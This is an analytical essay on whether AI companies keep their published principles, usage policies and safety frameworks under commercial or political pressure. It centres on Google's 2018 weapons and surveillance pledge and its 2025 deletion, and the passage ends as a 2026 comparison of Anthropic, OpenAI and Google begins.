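# Corporate AI principles checked against later company decisions

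## What companies promise about AI and how a promise is checked

Since about 2018, companies that develop artificial intelligence have published documents about what they will and will not do with it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) starts its review of 161 studies in that year because most technology companies took up the subject then. The documents range from a page or two of general aims to twenty pages of thresholds and procedures. The law did not require companies to write most of them, and companies can usually rewrite them. It is therefore unclear whether these documents change what a company does when following them would lose a contract, delay a product or anger a government.

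### Four kinds of commitment

AI principles are a company's published statement of what it will and will not do with AI, usually in general terms. In the 2025 version of its *AI Principles*, Google promises to deploy systems where "the likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Google itself decides which benefits count and what "substantially" means. The document contains no procedure for amendment and gives nobody outside Google a right to enforce it. Research reviewed in *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) indicates that abstract principles seldom come with concrete commitments or clear enforcement mechanisms.

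A usage policy sets out a company's rules for how customers may use its AI. Under the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, customers may not "integrate weapons onto drones, vehicles, or any unmanned or autonomous platforms". An outsider who knew what a customer had built could usually tell whether it broke that rule. The rules are binding by contract. Anthropic's terms for schools, for example, let customers use the service only in compliance with the policy. The company enforces the rules itself, through a team that monitors use and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. It also revises them once a year, according to its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). In that revision, Anthropic banned networks of fake sites meant to sway AI answers and lifted its blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake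 sites aimed at gaming AI answers*.

A usage policy binds customers, so it can be used to check the company's own conduct only when the company fails to enforce the rules, waives them for someone or changes them. Anthropic reserves the right to waive some rules for certain government customers. Its contracts with them may "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* contains the same clause. A government contract could therefore allow uses on the policy's list of prohibitions and still comply with the policy, as long as Anthropic had judged the remaining safeguards adequate.

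A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing advanced models for severe risks and for what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, includes promises that can be checked, such as "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months". It also provides for a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic mostly enforces the framework itself, but it promises to commission an outside review of its procedural compliance about once a year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that legislators in California, New York and the European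 Union drew on such frameworks. Anthropic deals with legal duties that go beyond its framework in separate documents.

A voluntary commitment is a pledge that a company makes publicly, to a government or jointly with other firms, with no legal penalty for breaking it. One of the pledges the White House secured in 2023 begins "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and sets no date or threshold. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did afterward. A signatory cannot rewrite a shared text like this alone, but it can stop following it with no penalty beyond damage to its reputation.

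### From the text to a verdict

An investigator checking a promise first needs the wording in force on the day of the decision. Companies revise their documents often, so that wording may differ from what is on the website today. Some companies make the earlier wording fairly easy to find. Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of the versions of its safety framework and marks the changes in most of the small revisions, though not in the large rewrites of October 2024 and February 2026. The web page for Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) shows an effective date and a link to the previous version. Outside archives help with other companies. ConductAtlas, a tracking site, stores dated captures of Google's principles along with a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash.

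A company can publish a policy on one day and put it into effect on another. Anthropic published its latest usage policy on 8 October 2026, and it took effect on 12 November. A decision about a customer on 20 October would fall under the old rules, even though the new ones were already public.

The investigator then identifies who made the decision, when they made it, and what it committed the company to do. A gradual change in practice has no specific date, unlike a signed contract or a product release. Companies also often make decisions months before the public learns of them. Suppose a company agrees a deal in March, rewrites its principles in April and announces both in May. The deal went against the old principles, but to outsiders the new ones appear to have come first.

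The next step is to decide what the words required. Wang and colleagues found that the White House pledges gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The pledge quoted above became several questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. A scorer still has to decide what counts as empowering a team. Specificity, meaning how far the wording lets an outsider decide whether the company met the commitment, varies from sentence to sentence within one document. Google's 2018 principles promised "appropriate opportunities for feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal", which almost any product could satisfy. They also ruled out designing or deploying AI for weapons, which was much more specific.

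With the date, the decision and the requirement settled, the investigator assigns one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | The company followed the text although doing so lost it money, time or a customer | The sacrifice, and conduct that matches the text |
| Untested | No decision has yet made the commitment costly to keep | No sign of a conflict between the text and the company's interests |
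| Amended first | The company changed or deleted the text before taking a decision that the old text would have ruled out | Both versions, with dates for the change and the decision |
| Reinterpreted | The text stayed the same and the company read it as allowing the decision | The company's reading, and wording loose enough to bear it |
| Breached | The company acted against the text in force at the time | Wording that rules out the act, and proof of the act |
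| Cannot be determined | The public record is too thin to say whether the company followed the text | A gap in the evidence on the act, its date or the wording |

The outcome "amended first" requires a company to change a promise and then do something the old wording excluded. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported that Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. By itself, that deletion meets only the first requirement.

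The line between "reinterpreted" and "breached" is the hardest to draw, and Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under its safety framework contains a small example of each. The company disclosed that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month interval expired. An outsider with the dates could have confirmed the delay, so this counts as a breach, though a trivial one. The company had also replaced some of the specified test tasks without updating the policy, and it explained that an ambiguity in the text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". This counts as "reinterpreted" because the wording allowed two readings and the company had acted on the one that suited it. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every instance, but the six labels record only whether a company followed its text, and the seriousness of any departure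 is a separate judgement.

Checking a promise also depends on who in the company decides what it means. Anthropic assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of its own staff. The officer may interpret the policy strictly, but people outside the company have no equivalent authority.

### Why cost matters, and a simple model

If a company promises not to do military work and never receives a military enquiry, its record doesn't show whether it would turn down an offer. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework contained a promise of this kind. According to GovAI, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In its current framework, Anthropic says that one developer pausing while others press ahead could leave the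 world less safe, and adds that "this situation has not yet arisen". By the company's own account, then, the framework never forced it to pause in this way while the original wording stood.

A simple model makes the role of cost more exact. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated its quantities for a real company. Let G be what the company gives up by keeping the promise, for example the profit on a contract it turns down. Let C be the cost it bears if outsiders notice a breach, p the probability that they notice, and A the cost of amending the text beforehand, in criticism, delay and internal conflict. Keeping the promise costs G. Breaching it costs pC on average. Amending costs A, after which the company can sign the contract without breaking its word. A company that looks only at these sums takes the cheapest course, so it keeps the promise only if

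G < pC and G < A.

The invented figures below are in millions of dollars, apart from p.

| Situation | G | p | C | pC | A | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest contract | 50 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 80 | Keep |
| Larger contract | 90 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 80 | Amend |
| Larger contract, text hard to amend | 90 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 150 | Keep |
| Larger contract, text hard to amend, breach hard to notice | 90 | 0.10 | 400 | 40 | 150 | Breach |
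| Rival ready to take the contract, text hard to amend | 130 | 0.25 | 400 | 100 | 150 | Breach |

The larger contract is worth 90 to the company, which is less than the expected penalty of 100 for breaching the promise but more than the 80 it would cost to amend the promise. The company therefore amends the promise and signs the contract. A check that counted only breaches would find no fault with the company, even though the promise did not stop the contract.

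The probability p is the product of two factors, the chance that outsiders learn of the decision and the chance that, once they know, they can show it violated the text. If each is 0.5, p is 0.25, as in most rows of the table. Specific wording raises the second factor. If that factor rises to 0.9, p becomes 0.45 and pC rises from 100 to 180. An external audit, in which people outside the company check non-public evidence, mainly raises the first factor and could have the same effect. With both at 0.9, p is 0.81 and pC is 324. Raising one factor does little if the other is very low, as when precise wording covers conduct that nobody can observe, or when an auditor with full access to the files has only a vague sentence to check them against. When a company reinterprets a promise, the first factor is high and the second is low, because everyone can see the reinterpretation but few can prove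 that it is a violation.

None of this helps if the company can amend its promise at little cost. In the second row, raising pC from 100 to 324 changes nothing, because the company would not have breached the promise anyway. The lower of pC and A limits what the promise can withstand, so a reform that raises only the higher one has no effect. A barrier to amendment can also do harm on its own. In the fifth row, the company would amend the promise if that still cost 80, but when amendment costs 150, a breach becomes the least costly option, with an expected cost of 100. The model predicts that specificity, audits and barriers to amendment are most effective together.

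Real documents only partly have these features. The annual outside review that Anthropic promises covers procedure and expressly excludes "substantive outcomes", so reviewers should be more likely to notice a missed report than a poor judgement about danger. The company also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that would deter staff from raising safety concerns publicly, which should make outsiders more likely to learn of a bad decision. Small amendments seem easy to make, since Anthropic issued five versions of the framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One change loosened the text by reducing the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people, but another added a check by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve the choice of external reviewers.

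Rivals mainly raise G. If a competitor will take the contract or launch first, a company loses more by refusing, and its refusal may not even prevent the outcome the promise was meant to prevent. C may also fall, since customers who disapprove have nowhere better to go. Anthropic gave a version of this argument for rewriting its framework, describing the situation as a collective action problem. It now promises to delay development of highly capable models, as needed to contain catastrophic risk, in two situations: when it has clear evidence that it is ahead, or when it has strong evidence that its competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. The company has thus limited its firmest promise to the circumstances in which G is lowest. This makes the promise easier to keep, but it also covers fewer of the cases in which outsiders would want it.

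Among other things, the model leaves out that executives may keep a promise because they believe in it, and that they may badly misjudge p. It also treats the wording of a promise as fixed, although companies choose their own wording and can be specific where they expect G to stay small. If specific promises are kept more often, part of the reason may be that they were easier to keep.

### The gap between policy and practice

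Sociologists described the gap between formal policy and daily work long before AI companies had principles. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*, argued that organisations adopt rules and departments partly because society expects them to. Conforming brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work. When the expected rules make work less efficient, organisations would lose legitimacy by dropping them, and enforcing them closely would only create a record of how poorly they fit. Organisations therefore keep the formal structure but let daily work vary with practical needs, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look too closely, goals stay vague, and inspections become ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them and try to ignore information on cure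 rates.

Companies can decouple policy from practice without anyone lying. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. This finding is relevant to the charge of "ethics washing", which means promoting an ethical image for the sake of reputation. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) faults companies for failing to turn their principles into regular practice, not for having them.

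Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the usual focus on the gap between policy and practice obscured a more prevalent gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does what it said it would do but the purpose is no better served. For example, a company might run every safety test it promised, using tests that fail to detect the danger. The six outcomes cover only the gap between policy and practice, which Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call the "classic" notion. A promise can therefore count as "kept at a cost" even if it achieved nothing.

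When Anthropic lengthened its evaluation interval from three months to six, it explained that the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. The company had also just missed the shorter deadline, and a sceptic may suspect that this prompted the change. Both reasons may have contributed, and the published record does not show how much each mattered.

People who try to connect principles to products inside companies report difficulty. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Colleagues supported their aims, but product launches took priority, so proposals that might have delayed a launch risked stalling. The benefits of ethics work were hard to express in the metrics that companies reward, and frequent reorganisations broke up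 the relationships the work relied on. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers studies from 2019 to August 2025, found more awareness, more professional routines and wider use of toolkits and guidelines than in the early years, but organisational support remained uneven.

There is a reasonable case that even vague principles do some good. Nobody drafting a policy can foresee every use of a new technology, and Meyer and Rowan themselves observed that general rules often fit particular situations badly. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping lists of required controls for future models, which it had found "overly rigid". A public statement can also give staff something to invoke. According to Ali and colleagues, ethics workers may be able to bring policy and practice back together by persuading colleagues and building coalitions, and a principle signed by the chief executive is some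 help in that. Anthropic also expects its non-binding roadmap to act as a "forcing function", a published target that gets difficult work done because missing it would be awkward. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of the roadmap's goals, one of which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects.

That evidence is modest because Anthropic set the goals and reported the results itself, and it might have started the projects anyway. The goals were also concrete enough to check whether the company had met them, so they are better evidence for the value of specific targets without penalties than for the value of vague language. When a principle has neither a target nor a deadline, its usefulness depends on whether staff have the standing to act on it, and the interviews by Ali and colleagues suggest that many do not.

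### What case histories leave out

Most of what the public knows about promises under pressure comes from individual cases, and journalists are more likely to report broken promises than kept ones. When a salesperson declines an enquiry because of the usage policy, the refusal usually does not make the news, and the would-be customer has little reason to mention it. Suppose that companies face 100 decisions in which keeping a promise is costly, and they keep their word in 70 and break it in 30. If journalists uncover 60 per cent of the broken promises and 10 per cent of the kept ones, the public record will contain 18 broken promises and seven kept. Anyone counting from that record would conclude that companies break their word 72 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent.

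The public record can also make companies look better than they are, because companies publicise refusals that reflect well on them and well-hidden breaches are not counted. Confidentiality hides both kept and broken promises. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies from the companies' own publications, acknowledge that a company may fulfil a pledge without disclosing how.

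Specific promises can appear to be broken more often than vague ones because their breaches are easier to prove. If companies made 100 promises of each type and broke 20 of each, but outsiders could prove 16 breaches of the specific promises and only four of the vague ones, the specific promises would appear to be broken four times as often. External audits also make breaches more visible. A raw count of scandals could therefore make promises look less reliable because they have the
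features that ought to make them stronger.

Even a thoroughly documented refusal does not show whether the company would have acted differently without its principles. A company that turned down a military contract may have done so because of its principles, because its engineers threatened to leave, or because the work was unprofitable. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the commitment changed their behaviour. Internal records from the time of a decision would help more than later explanations, but companies seldom release them. Research on practitioners has not provided the missing evidence. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

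## Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 Google gave up one Pentagon contract, published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance, and then declined to bid for a second, much larger contract. It deleted the pledge on 4 February 2025. Leaked emails and internal reports cover several of these decisions, so outsiders can compare the company's public statements with what its staff wrote at the time.

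### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage for military analysts. Google joined in September 2017 through another contractor, ECS Federal, on terms that allowed no press release without mutual consent. Emails from that month, published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), show that Google's defence sales staff expected $15 million over the first 18 months and eventually $250 million a year, and linked the work to a coming Pentagon cloud contract worth billions. Fei-Fei Li, head scientist of Google's cloud division, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, of the sales team, thought the news would come out anyway and wanted Google to release it on its own terms. Google did not, and journalists broke the story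 in March 2018.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told staff that the company's AI drone contract with the Pentagon was worth "only" $9 million. By April 2018, about 3,000 employees had signed an open letter against it, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020). Firstpost later reported more than 4,600 signatures and at least 13 resignations. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, 59 per cent of respondents supported Google's withdrawal and 9 per cent opposed it.

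Greene said publicly that the contract involved "low-res object identification" and that its main aim was to save lives. She refused to cancel it early, writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", but promised not to pursue follow-on contracts for Maven.

Google made this decision six days before it published its principles, so Maven cannot count as a test of them. Google did keep its promise about follow-on contracts, even though its sales staff had hoped for $250 million a year, but it kept the promise narrowly. It stopped supplying the AI for Maven but would still supply some of the computing power. In March 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, told employees that another company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service, without Google's AI tools. The Intercept (2019), which obtained his email, also reported that Google's internal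 ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. Google's engineers still had nine months of Maven work left when the principles appeared. The public record doesn't show what they did, so we can't tell whether that work complied with the principles.

### The four exclusions of June 2018

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the principles on 7 June 2018 and called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They consisted of seven general objectives and a list, headed "AI applications we will not pursue", of four areas in which Google said it would not "design or deploy" AI.

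The first was technology likely to cause "overall harm", but Google would go ahead despite a material risk if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Because Google made that judgment itself, an outsider could hardly ever show that it had broken this clause.

The second covered weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. This plainly rules out a missile guidance system. A tool like Maven's is harder to place because it labels objects, and an analyst might use the labels to plan a rescue or a strike. The word "implementation" extends the clause beyond a tool's purpose to how a customer uses it. But "principal" and "directly" narrow it again, because most uses of the tool may be harmless and several people may be involved between the labeling and a strike.

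The third exclusion covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google could still sell surveillance technology that complied with those norms, and it did not name a treaty or body that would define them. The fourth excluded technologies "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". A data centre or a general object detector has no such purpose, even if a customer uses it to violate those principles.

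One of the general objectives loosened the exclusions further. When judging likely uses, Google would consider whether it was providing "general-purpose tools" or custom work, and whether the technology was unique or widely available. Greene added the same day that Google could not control all downstream uses of its technology. The text does not make clear whether Google would have "deployed" AI for a weapon if an army built a targeting system on its cloud with tools that any customer can buy. This ambiguity affected most of Google's later military work.

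Google's pledge still allowed a good deal of military work, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google said it would actively look for more. Early news coverage, such as Inquirer's *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*, reported the permitted work alongside the ban. Google also left room for later changes. A copy of its principles page in the AGORA archive ends with the sentence "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve."

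### JEDI and the contract that replaced it

Google's sales staff had been watching the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) cloud contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reported that Google withdrew in October 2018, four days before bids were due. Google said it withdrew because it "couldn’t be assured" that the work would align with its AI principles and because parts of the contract went beyond its government security certifications. A Google representative said in the same statement, carried in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*, that the company would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors.

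This is the best-known case of Google following its principles, and it barely qualifies as "kept at a cost". Google acted consistently with the text and gave up a chance at a very large contract, though that chance may have been small. The Pentagon wanted a single winner, competitors believed that Amazon had an advantage, and Google lacked some of the certifications. A one-in-twenty chance at $10 billion would still have been worth $500 million in expected revenue, but a bidder that cannot meet the requirements gives up nothing by leaving. The principles also gave Google a more flattering reason to withdraw than its lack of certifications.

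Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes another decision that bears on the surveillance clause. The company wrote that in 2018 it had declined to release general-purpose facial recognition for other companies to build on, "despite potential business opportunities". By its own account, Google again kept its word at a cost, although it did not estimate the lost sales.

The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 and replaced it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract intended for several vendors, which Google pursued. At a company meeting, more than 1,000 employees backed a question about how JWCC differed from JEDI, which Google had turned down on principle. Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene, replied that Google would be "proud" to work with the department if selected, according to TechRadar's *Google's military cloud deal is still ruffling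 feathers internally*. In a blog post quoted by GovCon Wire, Kurian said the work would go through the company's AI principles process and gave personnel and medical records as examples of what the Pentagon might store. In 2022 Google won a place on the $9 billion contract, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

Kurian's examples fit the military work that Google had not ruled out in 2018. Sharing the contract may also have let Google choose among tasks, as it had wanted to do with JEDI. But the Pentagon doesn't publish a full account of what it runs on commercial clouds, so outsiders can't determine whether Google's work under JWCC stayed within the weapons clause.

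### Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google announced that it would supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract shared with Amazon. Four months earlier, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had assessed the deal for executives. They wrote that Israel could use Google's services for "the facilitation of human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank". The New York Times reviewed the documents for an article that Deccan Herald republished as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

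Before Google signed the Project Nimbus contract, its staff wrote that the company would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used the software, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Google could not restrict which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet, moved to the cloud. Customers could use the services for any purpose that did not break the law applying to them, and the contract was subject only to Israeli jurisdiction. A second report, written after Google had won the contract, adds that Israel could extend it to 23 years, with "limited ability for Google to walk away".

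Business for Social Responsibility, a human rights consultancy that Google had hired, recommended that Google withhold AI and machine-learning tools from the Israeli military, check that customers were using its services as intended, and write its AI principles into the contract. The last step would have made Google's commitments about its own conduct binding on the customer. Israel did not add the principles, but it accepted that Google could suspend customers who broke its terms of service or its acceptable use policy, which forbids using the technology to violate people's legal rights.

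That concession may have little effect. When asked whether Google could ever end its service to the government, an Israeli finance ministry lawyer said that the tender did not allow it. Google's staff also noted that if the company's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, the contract favoured the reading "most advantageous to the customer". As for the consultants' first recommendation, The Intercept reported in 2022 that Google had made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

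Google has consistently said that Nimbus is not meant for "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence services. It also says it reviews every government contract for compliance with its AI principles. The internal reports are partly consistent with the first statement, since they describe Nimbus as covering unclassified work and refer to a separate contract for classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its part in that contract.

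The decision to sign the Nimbus contract counts as "reinterpreted". In 2018 Google had given the lack of assurance about JEDI as a reason not to bid. In 2021, under the same text, it accepted Nimbus even though it expected to see very little of what the customer did. The wording allowed both readings because Google had promised not to deploy AI for weapons but had never promised to find out what its customers deployed. The first section's model used the chance that outsiders learn of a breach, but the terms Google accepted under Nimbus made it hard even for Google to learn of one.

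Little can be determined about what Israel then did with the tools, but a former employee has alleged one specific breach. According to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026), someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google's support staff in July 2024 to help make Gemini, Google's AI model, more reliable at identifying drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. Support staff ran internal tests and made suggestions. The former employee complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that this help violated the clauses on weapons and surveillance and that Google had therefore misled investors.

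Google denies a breach. It says that it answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. The Post pointed out that Google's video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then for 15 cents a minute. If those prices applied, $200 would cover about 39 hours of footage a month. The weapons clause also contained no exception for small customers. Whether Google broke its pledge cannot be determined in this case either, because the complaint offers no specific evidence that the footage was connected to operations in Gaza, and recognising soldiers from the air can serve purposes other than attacking them.

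### The revision of 4 February 2025

Google then removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue and reorganised the principles around three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| Subject | 2018 text | Text from February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy AI for them | Deleted |
| Surveillance | Ruled out where it violates internationally accepted norms | Deleted |
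| International law and human rights | Ruled out where the technology's purpose contravenes them | Oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" them, and with "user goals" and "social responsibility" |
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Essentially the same test |

The third row shows the subtlest change. A single product could put Google in breach of the old wording, but Google can satisfy the new wording by having a review process, whatever that process decides. The new wording was still in the version ConductAtlas captured in September 2026.

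James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the revision the same day in a blog post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and standards bodies had since produced common frameworks to guide it. They described a global competition for AI leadership in "an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not mention that Google had dropped the list. Three US senators objected to this omission in a letter released by Senator Markey's office (2025) and asked why Google had deleted the list.

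In *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the privacy group EPIC argued that Google had replaced its commitments with vague language and should put preventing harm ahead of profit. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The centre accepted that Google wanted to stay competitive, but asked the company to justify the change and specify its new safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2025) expected a race to the bottom.

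Hassabis gave a fuller defence in interviews. He told Axios that many companies now offered capable models, that "Western democratic values are under threat", and that Google had a duty to help where it was "uniquely suited" (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons. He also said the company's values had not changed, and told TIME that the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*).

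That last claim misdescribes the 2018 text. Google said it would weigh benefits in its general objectives and in the first exclusion. It ruled out weapons, unlawful surveillance and violations of international law without any such test, and those were the parts it later dropped.

The argument about democracies is stronger, but it supports a narrower change than the one Google made. If democratic states need advanced AI for their defence, Google had a reason to drop its ban on weapons, because some weapons are lawful and defensive, but no obvious reason to drop its ban on surveillance that violates accepted norms. The examples Hassabis gave Axios, defences against cyber and biological attacks, did not require the deletion, and Google had expressly permitted cybersecurity work in 2018. His point about competition supports both sides, because if many firms can supply similar models, a refusal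 by Google prevents less harm, but democracies also depend less on Google's help.

In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*), which made the deletion a case of "amended first". Some uses of AI in weapons are lawful, so Google could hardly have offered those terms under the 2018 text.

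### Why the pledge lasted and why it ended

The pledge stood for six years and eight months, partly because Google interpreted it in a way that allowed most of the military business it wanted. The company could sell general-purpose cloud services and AI tools to defence ministries while keeping the ban on weapons on its website. Under that interpretation, deleting the pledge would have brought bad publicity for little gain.

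The size of the contracts explains less than one might expect.

| Contract | Google's stake | Roughly per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Hoped-for growth to $250 million a year | $250 million | Gave it up |
| JEDI | $10 billion over ten years, if it won | $1 billion | Did not bid |
| Nimbus | $1.26 billion expected over seven years | $180 million | Signed |
| JWCC | A share of $9 billion among four vendors | Unknown | Joined |

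By these figures, Google gave up more in 2018 than it accepted in 2021. A second internal estimate for Nimbus was higher, at $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, but it included sales to Israeli banks and companies. Both Nimbus estimates were small for a business with $258 billion in sales in 2021. Nimbus mattered more as an opportunity for Google's cloud division, which was well behind Amazon and Microsoft and wanted credibility with military customers.

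Google also faced rivals throughout this period. Amazon was a contender for Maven in 2017. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, a Google employee warned colleagues that if they did not approve Israel's requests for more AI capacity, Israel might turn to Amazon. By 2025, as Hassabis said, there were many more suppliers of capable models.

Political motives fit the date of the revision better than commercial ones. Google published it about two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted. But Google kept its pledge in 2018, when Trump was also president and Google's withdrawal from Maven angered officials in Washington, and Pichai went to meet defence leaders to ease tensions. No leaked documents show how executives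 reached the 2025 decision, so how much politics mattered relative to commercial motives remains a guess.

The clearest change was in what staff could do about it. Belfield attributed the successes of AI workers' activism to a shared culture and to bargaining power, which they had because specialists were scarce and in high demand. He opened his paper with a remark by Hassabis, who had advised researchers to "vote with their feet" because they were in short supply. In the model, the risk that employees would leave discouraged the company from either breaching or amending a promise.

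Employees' power had weakened well before 2025. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google responded to the protests by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had since made organising harder. In April 2024 Google fired around 50 workers over sit-ins against Nimbus, and that October it barred unauthorised messages on office whiteboards. In 2026 about 1,000 people signed a staff letter against the classified Pentagon agreement, less than a quarter of the number who had signed against Maven. Google's management told employees at the time that it was proud to work with the military.

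## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered the same Pentagon demand in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told the Pentagon to write an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The provision lets the military use a model for any purpose the law allows, even if the supplier's own policies forbid it. By the end of April, Anthropic had refused the provision, OpenAI had accepted it with conditions, and Google had accepted it with fewer conditions. The three companies faced the same demand from the same customer within a few months, so their answers are easier to compare than Google's decisions of 2018 and 2021, which involved different customers and contracts.

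### Where each company started

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words and kept a narrower ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons. Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic loosened its rules for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", in which software selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

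The fullest account of Anthropic's arrangement is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the lawsuit that followed. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. The usage policy for these models allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The two remaining prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

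In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained after suing for them. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". OpenAI's old policy would have ruled out warfighting uses, but the company deleted that ban about 18 months before the deal, so its contract is a case of "amended first".

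The Pentagon knew about Anthropic's two prohibitions when it signed. One of its agencies had vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and the Pentagon identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

### Anthropic's refusal

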